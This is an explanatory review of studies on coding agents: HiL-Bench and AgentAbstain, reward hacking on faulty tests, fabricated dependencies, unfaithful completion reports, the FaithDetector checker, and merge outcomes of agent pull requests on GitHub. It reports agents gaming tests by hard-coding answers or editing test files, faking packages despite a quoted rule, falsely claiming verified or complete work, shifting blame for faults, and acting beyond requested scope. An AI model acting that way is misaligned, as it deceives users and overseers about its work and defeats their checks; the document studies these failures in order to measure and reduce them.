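A locked file causes an error, but many reasons to stop don't. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five necessary details from each task or made them ambiguous or contradictory. An agent could ask a simulated colleague for these details. For example, a specification might omit the value a program should return when it can't read its input. No command fails at that point, so the agent can invent a value and continue.

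Four models solved 67 to 85 per cent of the software tasks within three attempts when they had all the details, and 1.3 to 9.4 per cent when they had to notice the gaps and ask. One missed gap is enough to fail a task. If an agent found each of four gaps with a probability of 0.35, independently of the others, it would find all four in only 1.5 per cent of attempts. The share of gaps about which the agents asked a relevant question is therefore more informative than the success rate, and it was between 24 and 36 per cent.

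*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, which covered general office and travel work as well as technical work. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and because of it the agent should carry out one but refuse or ask about the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of pairs right. On average, agents correctly handled 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should perform and 59.1 per cent of those they should not.

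In some of these tasks, the reason to stop emerged only during the work. Liu and colleagues found that in 74 per cent of the failures on such tasks, the agent had seen the reason in a tool's output and proceeded anyway. Similarly, nearly every agent in ImpasseBench had the evidence, and many didn't act on it. In HiL-Bench, agents more often failed to notice that anything was missing, and a monitor that looks for error messages couldn't have helped them.

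### When the task itself is impossible

An agent that can't satisfy a test honestly may be able to make it pass anyway. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models nine programming problems with faulty tests, some of which rejected correct solutions. Without any remedy, agents gamed the tests in 23.6 per cent of runs by writing the expected answers into the program or altering the test files. A tool for reporting faulty tests reduced this to 15.0 per cent, a written policy against gaming to 9.7 per cent, and the two together to 5.3 per cent. Agents solved about as many problems as before. All the remaining cases came from the two Gemini models.

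Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, obtained a much less encouraging result with the same reporting tool. Deployment agents install whatever a program needs to run. Matter gave them small repositories that required a package the agents could not legitimately obtain, so the tests could pass only if the agent faked the package or changed the tests. Agents in two existing harnesses, Repo2Run and SetupX, usually faked it, and both harnesses mostly recorded a success, even though SetupX has separate agents for checking the result.

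After a rule against substitutes was added to SetupX's prompt, fakes appeared in 15 of 24 runs, down from 16 of 16. In one run, the agent quoted the rule and concluded that it should report a failure, then reconsidered and wrote the package anyway, saying it was "providing the missing dependency that the project requires".

Matter then built a simpler harness to compare remedies. Each cell in the table gives the number of runs, out of 16, in which the tests passed even though an honest setup was impossible.

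| Remedy | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| General policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| The same, with a rule that names substitute packages | 2 | 0 |
| Explicit instruction to stop and report | 3 | 0 |
| The same, with the reporting tool and an automatic end after a report | 0 | 0 |

Neither model used the reporting tool when it was the only remedy, possibly because Matter kept the original list of problems to report, which did not include missing packages. The agents in ImpasseBench also rarely filed tickets about missing packages, even though their instructions covered infrastructure problems in general. Agents may see a missing package as ordinary work because their job is to write code.

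Prohibiting the substitute without giving the agent a clear way to stop made it persist too long. Under the explicit instruction, Qwen3.5-Plus produced a fake in only three of 16 runs, but the other 13 continued to the 60-step limit. With the reporting tool and the automatic end, 15 of 16 runs finished with a report of failure.

The best remedy did not transfer easily to the existing harnesses. SetupX stopped producing fakes only after Matter converted all its actions, including the request for help, into tool calls of the same kind. In Repo2Run, that change still left 13 fakes in 16 runs. The fakes disappeared when Matter also replaced the original prompt and removed a reminder to make the tests pass, which had been repeated after every step. The samples are small and cover only two kinds of missing package, so the counts may not hold elsewhere. The agents configured a third repository,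 whose setup was possible, in every graded run, so the remedies hadn't simply made them give up.

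## What agents told their users: completion claims in recorded coding sessions

Most runs end with a message telling the user what the agent did, rather than a help ticket admitting that it is stuck. A developer who didn't watch the run may have little other information when deciding whether to accept the work. Some developers publish whole sessions, so researchers can check these messages against the agent's commands and edits.

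In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories for moments when a developer objected to something the agent did. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. About 60 per cent took place in code editors such as Cursor, and most of the others used Claude Code on the command line.

GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and recorded every episode in which the developer corrected the agent or complained, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, it discarded records that the quotations didn't support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93 per cent genuine. An episode can have more than one label, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

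| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the bug | 11.56% |
| Acted beyond the request | 10.20% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% |

These are shares of the episodes, not of all sessions. In one misreporting episode, a developer asked the agent to confirm that a task was finished and the feature worked. The agent said that all ten parts were complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error because the database had no column for it.

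The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026 while misreporting made up a growing share of them, so false reports did not necessarily become more common. The rise in share was also not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues looked at editor and command-line sessions separately.

### More than the user asked, and less

Agents that went beyond the request often treated a question as permission to edit, or a narrow task as permission to change much more. When one developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format, the agent assumed this was a mistake and changed the slides' aspect ratio, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape. Among episodes with a recorded ending, developers took over the work more often after overreach than after any other problem. Tang and colleagues suggest this may be because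 clicking "undo" is easier than explaining what to reverse.

The study has no category for doing less than the user asked, so it gives no separate figure for work that fell short. Skipping a required step counts as breaking an instruction, and presenting unfinished work as finished counts as misreporting. The two problems overlapped in 27.56 per cent of the misreporting episodes, where the agent reported that it had met a condition set by the developer although the conversation showed otherwise.

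Exceeding a request can also affect whether a company releases a model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The decision isn't specific evidence about oversized code changes, because an agent can also exceed its authority without writing unrequested code, for example by using a system it has no permission to enter.

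### Two samples of work reports

Because developers can object only to what they notice, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied two separate samples in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They call a claim unfaithful if the session records contradict it or if it goes beyond what those records establish. An unfaithful claim can still be true, for example if an agent says that a feature works without having tried it and the feature does work.

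The first sample came from 1,221 misreporting records that Tang and colleagues had collected. It included only cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. The second came from 500 other sessions drawn at random from SWE-chat, a public collection of command-line sessions, with at most one report from each. One researcher compared the reports with the records, and another checked the results.

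| | Disputed claims | Random reports |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 339 claims from 258 cases | 435 reports |
| Reason for inclusion | The user objected and the agent conceded | Random choice of session |
| Useful for | The kinds of unfaithful claim | How often reports contain one |
| Main result | 69.3% overstated success | 37.24% had at least one unfaithful claim |

Users may notice an unfinished feature more readily than a wrong explanation of a bug, in which case overstated success would be overrepresented among the disputed claims. Multiplying the two percentages therefore does not establish that about a quarter of all reports overstate success.

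In the random sample, 162 reports had at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Users probably leave many such claims unchallenged. The figures from Tang and colleagues imply about 3,640 misreporting episodes, so their search found an objection to a false report in at most 18 per cent of sessions. Yang and colleagues, who counted unfaithful claims whether or not anyone complained, found at least one in 37.24 per cent of individual reports. The two studies used different criteria and partly different sessions, so the gap is only a rough indication.

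The next table groups the disputed claims by what the agent got wrong in its report. The first three rows cover the 235 claims that overstated success. A few claims belong in more than one row.

| Problem | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calling work complete or correct when a part was missing | 110 | "Done", after pushing changes to a branch that the pull request did not use |
| Promising behaviour under a condition the code did not handle | 71 | Telling the user to search again to see all findings, although the page still requested only 100 |
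| Treating an intermediate result as proof that a feature worked | 56 | Assuring the user that a plugin would start, after testing it only with a simulated client |
| Misreporting a number, an action or the result of a check | 45 | "All clean", based on a line that showed only that the linter had run |
| Giving an unproven cause or an incorrect technical rule | 42 | Blaming silent audio on one component that no test had isolated |
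| Crediting work or information to the wrong source, object or version | 28 | Saying that a fix was in a pull request that had merged before the fix existed |

Most of these reports describe some real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but then pushed the changes to the wrong place. A reviewer who looked only for signs of activity would have missed the error.

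### "All changes are in place"

In one of the disputed cases, a user wanted a page to offer a dropdown list of domains. The agent edited the `IpMappingForm` component and the server code behind it, ran a build that passed, and reported "All changes are in place". But the page also had separate controls for adding and editing entries directly, and these still used text boxes.

The report combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

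| Claim | Evidence | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed the form and the server code | The recorded edits | Yes |
| The changed code builds | The successful build | Yes |
| Users can choose a domain from a dropdown wherever the task requires it | None, and a later inspection found text boxes | No |

The edits show what changed in the files the agent touched, but not which other files needed the same change. The build couldn't reveal the omission because a page with the old text boxes is still valid code and builds successfully.

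To support the third claim, the agent needed to list every place where a user can enter a domain. It could have searched the page's code for them, then opened the page and tried to add and edit an entry. It would then have found the text boxes before reporting to the user. If it couldn't run the page, it could still have reported accurately: "I added the dropdown to the mapping form and the build passes. I have not checked the page's other controls."

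Yang and colleagues recommend that agents report what they checked, under what conditions, and what remains unverified. The information a report leaves out may be what the next person most needs. Many of the help tickets in ImpasseBench had similar omissions.

### A true test result and a conclusion that is too wide

A build checks little, so its limits are easy to see. A test written for a specific bug can also pass for the wrong reason, though it looks like much stronger evidence. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces an example in Django, a Python web framework.

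Programs often hold text in memory for a moment before displaying it. Flushing sends the waiting text on immediately. Django's commands write through a wrapper, a thin layer of code around the real output, and calling the wrapper's `flush` had no effect on that output. The official test replaces the real output with a stand-in that records which functions the wrapper calls:

1. Write "Working...".
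2. Call `flush`.
3. Write "OK".
4. Check that the stand-in has received at least one flush.

An agent running on Qwen3-Coder-30B made the wrapper flush after every write but left the `flush` function unchanged. The test passed because the stand-in now received flushes from the writes in steps 1 and 3. Step 2 still did nothing, so the agent was wrong to conclude that it had fixed the bug.

Gao showed this by clearing the stand-in's record after a write and then calling `flush` alone, after which the stand-in had received no flush. The patch also introduced an error when writing to output objects that have no flush function. Another model, Devstral Small 2, wrote patches that passed both of these extra checks. Both models' patches passed the official test, so nobody could have told the good repair from the bad one by that result alone.

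In the fourth outcome for `spend`, the agent made a simpler version of the same mistake by testing only `average`. In both cases, someone needed to test the behaviour the user cared about separately from anything else that could make the test pass.

Sometimes an agent claims success without even a passing test. In another Django task, Devstral's edit broke a function that the test runner needed to start. Neither of the requested test suites produced a result, but the agent still claimed a fix. Three runs with the Qwen model also prevented the tests from starting, but those runs ended as unresolved.

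A model can reach the correct verdict and still describe the evidence inaccurately. In a separate experiment, Gao gave two models records of test runs and asked them to interpret the results. The models returned 122 of the 128 planned answers, all with the correct verdict, but 16 misreported facts and another 11 claimed more than the evidence allowed. The other 95 had neither problem. The repair experiments used small open models on selected bugs, so their examples show how a conclusion can go beyond its evidence, but not how often this happens.

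### Runs that certified themselves complete

Many tasks don't come with a test that shows whether the work is finished, so the agent has to devise its own. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined such cases while comparing combinations of models and harnesses on several benchmarks, including 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Moonshot's Kimi K3 failed 45 of these tasks in a harness built from the openJiuwen framework. It wrote a final report in 35 of the failures, and each time it said it had verified every requirement.

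Kimi K3 passed the other 18 tasks. Even if it had claimed full verification on all of them, the claim would have been true in only 18 of 53 reports, about a third. The claim was therefore a poor reason to accept the work on these tasks.

In one failed task, the agent had to design the chip for a simple game console. The chip's simulated video output had to match a reference picture exactly, but the agent couldn't see the reference, so it wrote its own model of the console and compared the chip's output with the model's. Real repairs removed most of the differences. The agent then compared frame 60 from its model with frame 40 from the chip, found no differences, and reported a pixel-perfect result. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

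The harness had prompted the agent to check every requirement again before finishing. The agent took seven more turns to do this but used the same faulty comparison, so it reached the same conclusion. A reminder to verify doesn't help much if the agent repeats a check that can't detect the error. In another harness, Kimi K3 removed the remaining defect itself and passed.

Three of the 35 reports came from runs in which the agent had noticed a discrepancy. Each time, the agent blamed something other than its own work, such as a fault in its test program, and the grader later failed it on that point. Rajasekaran's evaluator at Anthropic at first excused faults in a similar way.

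### What agents claimed in AgentSWE

An agent that admits a failure gives the user reason to look further, but it could be wrong about the failure. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether admissions of failure are more reliable than claims of success. The researchers gave coding agents 25 tasks that involved creating, extending or improving other agents. For the creation and extension tasks, the coding agent saw two examples of what the customer wanted, and the researchers tested the finished product on six hidden cases. The main comparison covered five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

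Six of 42 final reports from the creation tasks and three of 19 from the improvement tasks contradicted the files, commands or feedback from their own runs. All nine claimed completion. None of the reports that admitted partial failure contradicted these records.

This fits the pattern in the disputed claims, where most errors also made the work look better than it was. A reviewer therefore has some reason to trust an agent's admission of a fault more than its claim of success. But the evidence is limited to nine contradicted reports, and AI agents proposed the labels that the researchers reviewed. An agent can also admit one fault and leave out others.

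Nine out of 61 reports is about 15 per cent, well below the 37.24 per cent in the random sample of developer sessions. The lower figure doesn't show that these agents were more honest, because Wang and colleagues counted only claims that the records contradicted, while Yang and colleagues also counted claims without enough support.

A report free of contradictions also doesn't mean that the product works. Eleven creation runs ended development with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples, but their products averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One product had the answers to its two examples written into the code. An agent could truthfully report its high score and still deliver a product that fails when the customer uses it.

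Some of the products misreported their own work too. In 13 of the 33 extension runs that delivered anything, the extended agent reported outcomes that were inconsistent with its logs or saved data. One tool for updating documentation left four of the five required categories of output empty in every hidden case, yet reported each run as complete. A customer using such a tool would get a false report each time it ran.

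### The work after a user objects

Yang and colleagues also measured how long it took to deal with a problem after a user challenged a claim. In 286 cases whose beginning and end they could determine, the medians were three further user turns and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent time. A few long cases raised the averages to 4.3 turns and 12.71 minutes, and the slowest tenth took more than 32 minutes.

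In the case of the misdirected "Done", the user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent checked the branch and pushed again, but the pull request didn't change. The agent eventually found that it had been pushing to the main repository, while the pull request used a branch in the contributor's own copy of the repository. It pushed the changes there and confirmed that the conflicts were gone.

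The 12.71 minutes cover only the time the agent spent responding and running commands, not the time the user spent reading, thinking and testing, so the user may have lost more time than this. But some of the recorded work was finishing the task, which would have been necessary even after an honest report. The figure therefore measures how long the problem took to handle, not the time added by the false claim.

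Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28 per cent of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90 per cent in a random selection from other sessions. Excluding the first objections, the share was still 30.71 per cent. The broken software may have annoyed users as much as the report did, and the study can't separate the two. It also can't measure the harm from claims that nobody challenged, including any error that a later developer or agent took as fact.

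### How FaithDetector checks a report

To catch such claims before a user relies on them, Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a checking program that uses GPT-6 Astra. It receives the final report and the record of the work that came before it, but not the user's later objections or any later repairs. It then takes three steps:

1. It picks out the statements in the report that the record could confirm or contradict.
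2. It compares each statement with the record, using the types of error found in the disputed claims as a guide. For a claim of completion, it looks at what the task required and which conditions the agent tested. For a test result, it looks at whether the result belongs to the file and version named in the report.
3. It labels the statement as faithful or unfaithful, and gives the relevant excerpt, the evidence and a reason.

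For example, one agent reported building a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. The saved code instead loaded them when the user clicked a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the difference, but the baseline, the same model given the plain question "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?", did not.

The researchers tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports, using their own labels as the correct answers. They published rates, from which the approximate numbers of claims can be calculated.

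| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims it flagged | 421 | 289 |
| Unfaithful claims it missed | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims it flagged by mistake | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision, P, is the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, here 421 / (421 + 42) = 90.93 per cent. Recall, R, is the share of unfaithful claims that the detector flags, here 421 / (421 + 63) = 86.98 per cent. The F1 score is

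F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which gives 88.91 per cent for unfaithful claims. The same calculation gives 97.21 per cent for faithful claims, and macro-F1 is the average of the two, 93.06 per cent.

The score applies to individual claims, and the average report had nearly six. FaithDetector made 105 errors in 409 reports, about one for every four. It missed 13 per cent of the unfaithful claims, so a developer can't treat a report as verified just because it has no warnings.

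The score leaves out claims the researchers couldn't settle from the records and any they missed. Their labels also depend on how much evidence they considered enough. For example, one agent said that an installation command had created a file. The command normally does so, and the researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not checked that the file existed.

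FaithDetector reads records and doesn't run the software. For the page with the missing dropdowns, it might detect that the agent had never looked at the other controls, but it couldn't open the page and find the text boxes. It also can't determine whether a true and well-supported report describes work that was worth doing.

All the test sessions came from public repositories whose developers chose to share their logs, so the score may not hold for private company code. The method and the baseline also had different instructions and output formats, so comparing them doesn't show whether the list of error types caused the difference in their results. Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether developers make better decisions when they see the warnings.

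They suggest that such a detector could also help train agents to report more accurately, but warn that an agent might learn to evade it. Rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would favour those that say as little as possible. They therefore propose scoring an overstated report, an accurate one and an overcautious one on the same work, so that an agent earns credit for stating what it did finish.

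## Agent pull requests on GitHub: what was merged, refused or abandoned

A developer can believe every claim in an agent's report and still not want the change. On GitHub this decision is public, because somebody merges the pull request, closes it without merging, or leaves it open. Researchers have collected almost a million agent pull requests and used these outcomes to judge the agents. The outcomes are easy to count but harder to interpret, because the person who merged a change may have reviewed it carefully, or may have written the prompt and simply clicked merge.

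### The AIDev dataset

Most of this research uses *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents opened in 116,211 repositories up to 1 August 2025. Most analyses use a subset of 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which also includes reviews, comments and diffs. OpenAI's Codex opened 21,799 of these and Claude Code only 459, so totals for all agents combined mainly reflect Codex's pull requests.

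Agent pull requests are also concentrated in a small share of repositories. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that the 404 repositories with at least ten agent pull requests each made up 14 per cent of the repositories in the subset but received 83 per cent of its pull requests.

GitHub has no general label for code written by an agent, so researchers searched for traces that each agent leaves. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) lists the searches, and *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes where each agent gets its tasks.

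| Agent | Trace | Usual source of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | A branch name starting with `codex/` | A developer's prompt |
| Copilot | A branch name starting with `copilot/`, and Copilot's account | An issue that a maintainer assigns to it |
| Cursor | A branch name starting with `cursor/` | A developer's prompt |
| Claude Code | The words "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | A developer's prompt |
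| Devin | Devin's own bot account | A request by chat or web page, though Devin can also explore the code and select tasks |

The searches miss agent pull requests when users have removed the traces. Robbes and colleagues point out that Claude Code has a setting that omits its signature and that Codex users can change the branch name. The "human" pull requests in these studies therefore probably include some unrecognised agent work.

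A person chose the task for most of these agents, so when a project closes a pull request because nobody wants the feature, the developer who asked for it may have misjudged the demand.

AIDev is also dated. Codex came out in May 2025, and the dataset covers only its first eleven weeks. The results therefore describe mid-2025 models and people who were still learning to use them.

### What agents submit and how often projects merge it

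*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of the pull requests added features, 24 per cent fixed bugs and 12 per cent changed documentation, based on a language model's classification. These agents did not limit themselves to the small, safe changes that Lin saw in his first group of agents at Cursor.

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) reports that projects merged 84 per cent of agents' pull requests for documentation, 79 per cent for continuous integration, 64 per cent for bug fixes and 55 per cent for performance improvements. The rate for features works out at about 71 per cent.

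The rates for individual agents depend on how researchers treat pull requests that are still open. Ehsani's team counted them as not merged. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) left them out. The second of these papers also used newer data, up to 20 November 2025, from 489 Python projects.

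| Author | Merged, open ones included | Merged, open ones left out | Python projects, open ones left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.6% | 53.8% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.3% | 75.8% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 55.0% | 69.4% |
| People | – | 82.6% | – |

Excluding open pull requests raises Copilot's merge rate by 12 points, because more than a fifth of its pull requests were still waiting for a decision. Copilot ranks last in the first two columns and third in the Python projects. The table can't show whether the ranking differs because the agents changed between August and November or because Python projects treat them differently.

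The comparison between agents and people also varies. Codex does slightly better than people in the middle column. But in the earliest version of AIDev, which used repositories with at least 500 stars and counted pull requests that were still open, projects merged 76.8 per cent of human pull requests and 65.3 per cent of those from Codex. People had higher merge rates for features, bug fixes and performance. For documentation, the rates were 88.6 per cent for Codex, 85.7 per cent for Claude Code and 76.5 per cent for people. Li and colleagues suggest that language models are well suited to documentation and that reviewers accept it more easily because a mistake in it can't break the program.

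Projects merged 81 per cent of the features from Codex and 38 per cent of those from Copilot, so the kind of work doesn't explain the gap between the two agents. Copilot's pull requests apparently faced stricter review, which may explain part of it. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 364 merged pull requests and found that a reviewer had asked the agent for revisions or added commits in 29 of the 49 from Copilot and one of the 167 from Codex.

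Larger pull requests were slightly less likely to be merged. In random pairs of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the unmerged one is larger more often than the merged one, by 17 percentage points. Failed checks mattered more. In Ehsani and colleagues' model, each additional failed check was associated with about 15 per cent lower odds of a merge.

### Reasons for refusal

Several teams read refused pull requests one by one to find out why they failed. In these studies, a refused pull request is one that a person or an automatic rule closed without merging. Nakashima's team took 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from people, 654 in all. Ehsani's team selected 600 from agents, of which 562 were still accessible. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) examined 326 bug fixes.

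The studies use different categories, so the next table puts these into common groups. It covers only agent pull requests. The numbers for the sample of 545 are calculated from percentages.

| Reason for closing | Sample of 562 | Sample of 545 | Sample of 326 fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer, no activity or no clear explanation | 228 | 425 | 76 |
| Another pull request or solution took its place | 142 | 50 | 72 |
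| Faulty code or design, or failed builds and tests | 133 | 15 | 126 |
| Unwanted, oversized, low-priority or obsolete | 24 | 23 | 26 |
| Other | 35 | 32 | 26 |

All three teams drew on AIDev, so their samples may overlap and their findings are not independent. The teams also differed in what they accepted as an explanation for a refusal. Nakashima's team relied on the review discussion, and 69 per cent of the agent pull requests in its sample had no comment explaining the refusal. A pull request with a failed build and no comments could therefore count as unexplained in one study and as faulty code in another.

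Even researchers who read similar material disagreed about how many refusals were unexplained. Alam's team found that 13 of 326 fixes were closed without a stated reason. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) found no clear reason for 151 of 306, although they also consulted test results. Their sample left out Codex, which accounted for 50 of the 59 test failures that Alam's team found. The exact percentages are not very reliable, but in all these samples many refusals had causes other than bad code.

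Peralta's team reached a similar conclusion from a sample limited to pull requests on which at least one person had commented. It attributed 35.7 per cent of 353 refusals to a clear failure by the agent and 31.2 per cent to the way the project organised its work. It could find no reason for the remaining 33.1 per cent.

### Abandoned work and duplicates

The largest group in the sample of 562 is pull requests that no person had meaningfully reviewed, so their closure is not evidence about the quality of the code. Devin also closes its own pull requests when nobody responds. In one closing message, it gave the reason as more than seven days without activity. Inactivity accounts for 35 of the 109 refused Devin pull requests that Nakashima and colleagues read.

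Some developers never meant to merge the work. One opened a pull request "to see how copilot would handle this", and 16 of the 545 pull requests were such experiments. Other developers opened a pull request and closed it themselves the same day without discussion. Counting these discarded attempts as refusals by a project makes the agent's work look less acceptable to maintainers than it was.

In other cases the agent didn't complete the job. Abujadallah and colleagues attribute 23 of their 306 refused fixes to an agent that crashed, became unreachable or produced unusable output, and three more to a limit on requests. One developer gave up on a Devin session that had apparently stopped working, did the work another way and closed the pull request. In these cases the agent hadn't delivered a usable change for anyone to judge.

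Duplicates are harder to interpret. An agent that submits a fix for a bug when someone else has already opened one has failed to check something it could have looked up, as Pomona did at first. But an agent can't know that a colleague will open a better version the next day. A maintainer may also close a pull request because another combines all the related changes, as happened in Ehsani and colleagues' sample. The studies don't count these situations separately, so the 142 duplicates can't all be counted as errors by agents.

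### Refusals that concern value

Only the fourth row of the table gives direct evidence of whether a change was worth having, and it covers 4 to 8 per cent of the refusals. In one case a maintainer wrote "This is a LOT to review" and asked for smaller pull requests. In another, the contributor apologised for the size of an agent's change, closed it and promised to split it up. Nakashima's team found eight agent pull requests that failed because they were too large, seven of them from Claude Code. None of the 109 pull requests from people failed for that reason. Six other agent pull requests added no clear value, and four did not fit the project's direction.

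One project owner closed a pull request from Claude Code and wrote that he would "name and shame such contributions with the SLOP badge". The researchers recorded this as a lack of confidence in AI-generated code, which concerns trust as much as the value of the contribution.

Three of the 109 refused human pull requests did not fit the project's interests, a higher share than among refused agent pull requests. The numbers are too small for either difference to show whether agents or people judge value better.

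The true share of pull requests refused for low value is probably higher than 4 to 8 per cent. A maintainer who finds a change pointless may close it without comment or never look at it, and both cases fall in the first row of the table. Some low-priority fixes were also reasonable when they were assigned and became obsolete later. Most importantly, a study of refusals misses trivial changes that maintainers merged. If an agent makes an unnecessary edit to a comment and the maintainer accepts it out of politeness, the dataset records a success.

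Refused pull requests still take up people's attention. Abujadallah and colleagues found that fixes closed for lack of relevance had a median of three comments, compared with two for merged fixes. Fixes closed because of a faulty implementation had a median of 103 changed lines. None of these studies measured the time people spent, and comments and changed lines are rough substitutes for it.

### How a higher merge rate can hide a worse agent

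Agents do different mixes of work, and this alone can make their merge rates misleading. Suppose two hypothetical agents each open 100 pull requests.

| | Documentation | Features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 81 of 90 merged (90%) | 5 of 10 merged (50%) | 86 of 100 |
| Agent B | 19 of 20 merged (95%) | 48 of 80 merged (60%) | 67 of 100 |

Agent B has the higher rate for both kinds of work, yet its total is 19 points lower. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. It occurs because the total is a weighted average,

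total rate = (share of documentation × documentation rate) + (share of features × feature rate)

and agent A gives 90 per cent of its weight to the kind of work that projects accept more easily. If each agent did 50 documentation changes and 50 features at the same rates, A would have 70 merges and B would have 77.5.

Sorting pull requests by kind of work removes this distortion but leaves another, because each merge counts once whether it corrects a misspelt word or adds the missing support for a second currency to `spend`. A company that rewarded the total number of merges would favour agent A, and a developer who wanted to please the company would give agents more documentation to edit.

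The rate also depends on where the pull request goes. Russo used a statistical model that divides the variation in waiting times into a part between repositories and a part within them. The share between repositories is

ICC = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance between repositories and σ² the variance among pull requests in the same repository. After allowing for the size of the change, the kind of work, the agent and several features of the project, this share was 0.39. About two-fifths of the remaining variation in how long agent pull requests waited therefore depended on which repository received them.

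Russo compared agent and human pull requests in the same 280 repositories. The variance between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents as for humans, and refusals showed the same pattern. Knowing the project therefore helps more in predicting the outcome of an agent's pull request than of a person's. Two equally skilled agents can have different merge rates because their pull requests go to different maintainers. Few projects had stated rules for agent contributions at the time, so Russo could not test whether such rules explain the difference between agents and humans.

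### One person prompts, reviews and merges

Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, examined who handled agent pull requests between May and July 2025. In 78.9 per cent of cases, a single developer both reviewed the agent's work and modified it. Including other arrangements, only one person was involved in 88.7 per cent of cases. Large projects involved several people more often, but having one person was still most common.

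The person who reviews an agent's pull request is often the one who prompted the agent. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the developer who had started the agent was the only one to examine 40.1 per cent of its pull requests. The corresponding figure for human pull requests was 21.5 per cent. A developer who asks an agent for a feature has already decided that it is worth having. If no one else reviews the pull request, a merge shows that the result was acceptable to that developer but provides no second opinion on whether the project needed it.

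In AIDev's subset, 57.7 per cent of the merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of opening. A developer working with Codex or Claude Code can inspect the changes before opening the pull request, so a fast merge doesn't prove that nobody read them. But GitHub often has no record of that inspection, if there was one.

Involving more people made little difference to the merge rate. Raida told Help Net Security, in *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, that projects merged 81.2 per cent of pull requests with one reviewer and 80.3 per cent of those with several people. However, lone developers mostly handled features while groups mostly handled fixes, so the two rates cover different kinds of work. More people may also have improved a change before merging it, which the merge rate doesn't measure. The changes reviewers ask agents to make are better evidence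 of what reviewers add.

It is unclear whether independent review is becoming more common. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests without any human review fell from over 50 per cent in mid-2025 to near the level for human pull requests, about 14 per cent, by early 2026. But they warn that the result depends on how the developer who started the agent is classified. Agent pull requests get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

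Agents open pull requests from different kinds of accounts, which makes this ambiguity worse. Copilot and Devin use their own names, so a developer who merges one of their pull requests appears to be approving someone else's work. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the developer's account, so the developer appears to be merging their own code.

### Newer models and an unchanged merge rate

Newer data confirm that agents' pull requests are often merged quickly. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 18,375 agent-supported pull requests in 391 mostly small Java repositories. The median agent-supported pull request changed 93 lines of Java and took 0.6 hours to merge, compared with 52 lines and 9.7 hours for human pull requests. If reviewers read both with equal care, the larger changes should take longer.

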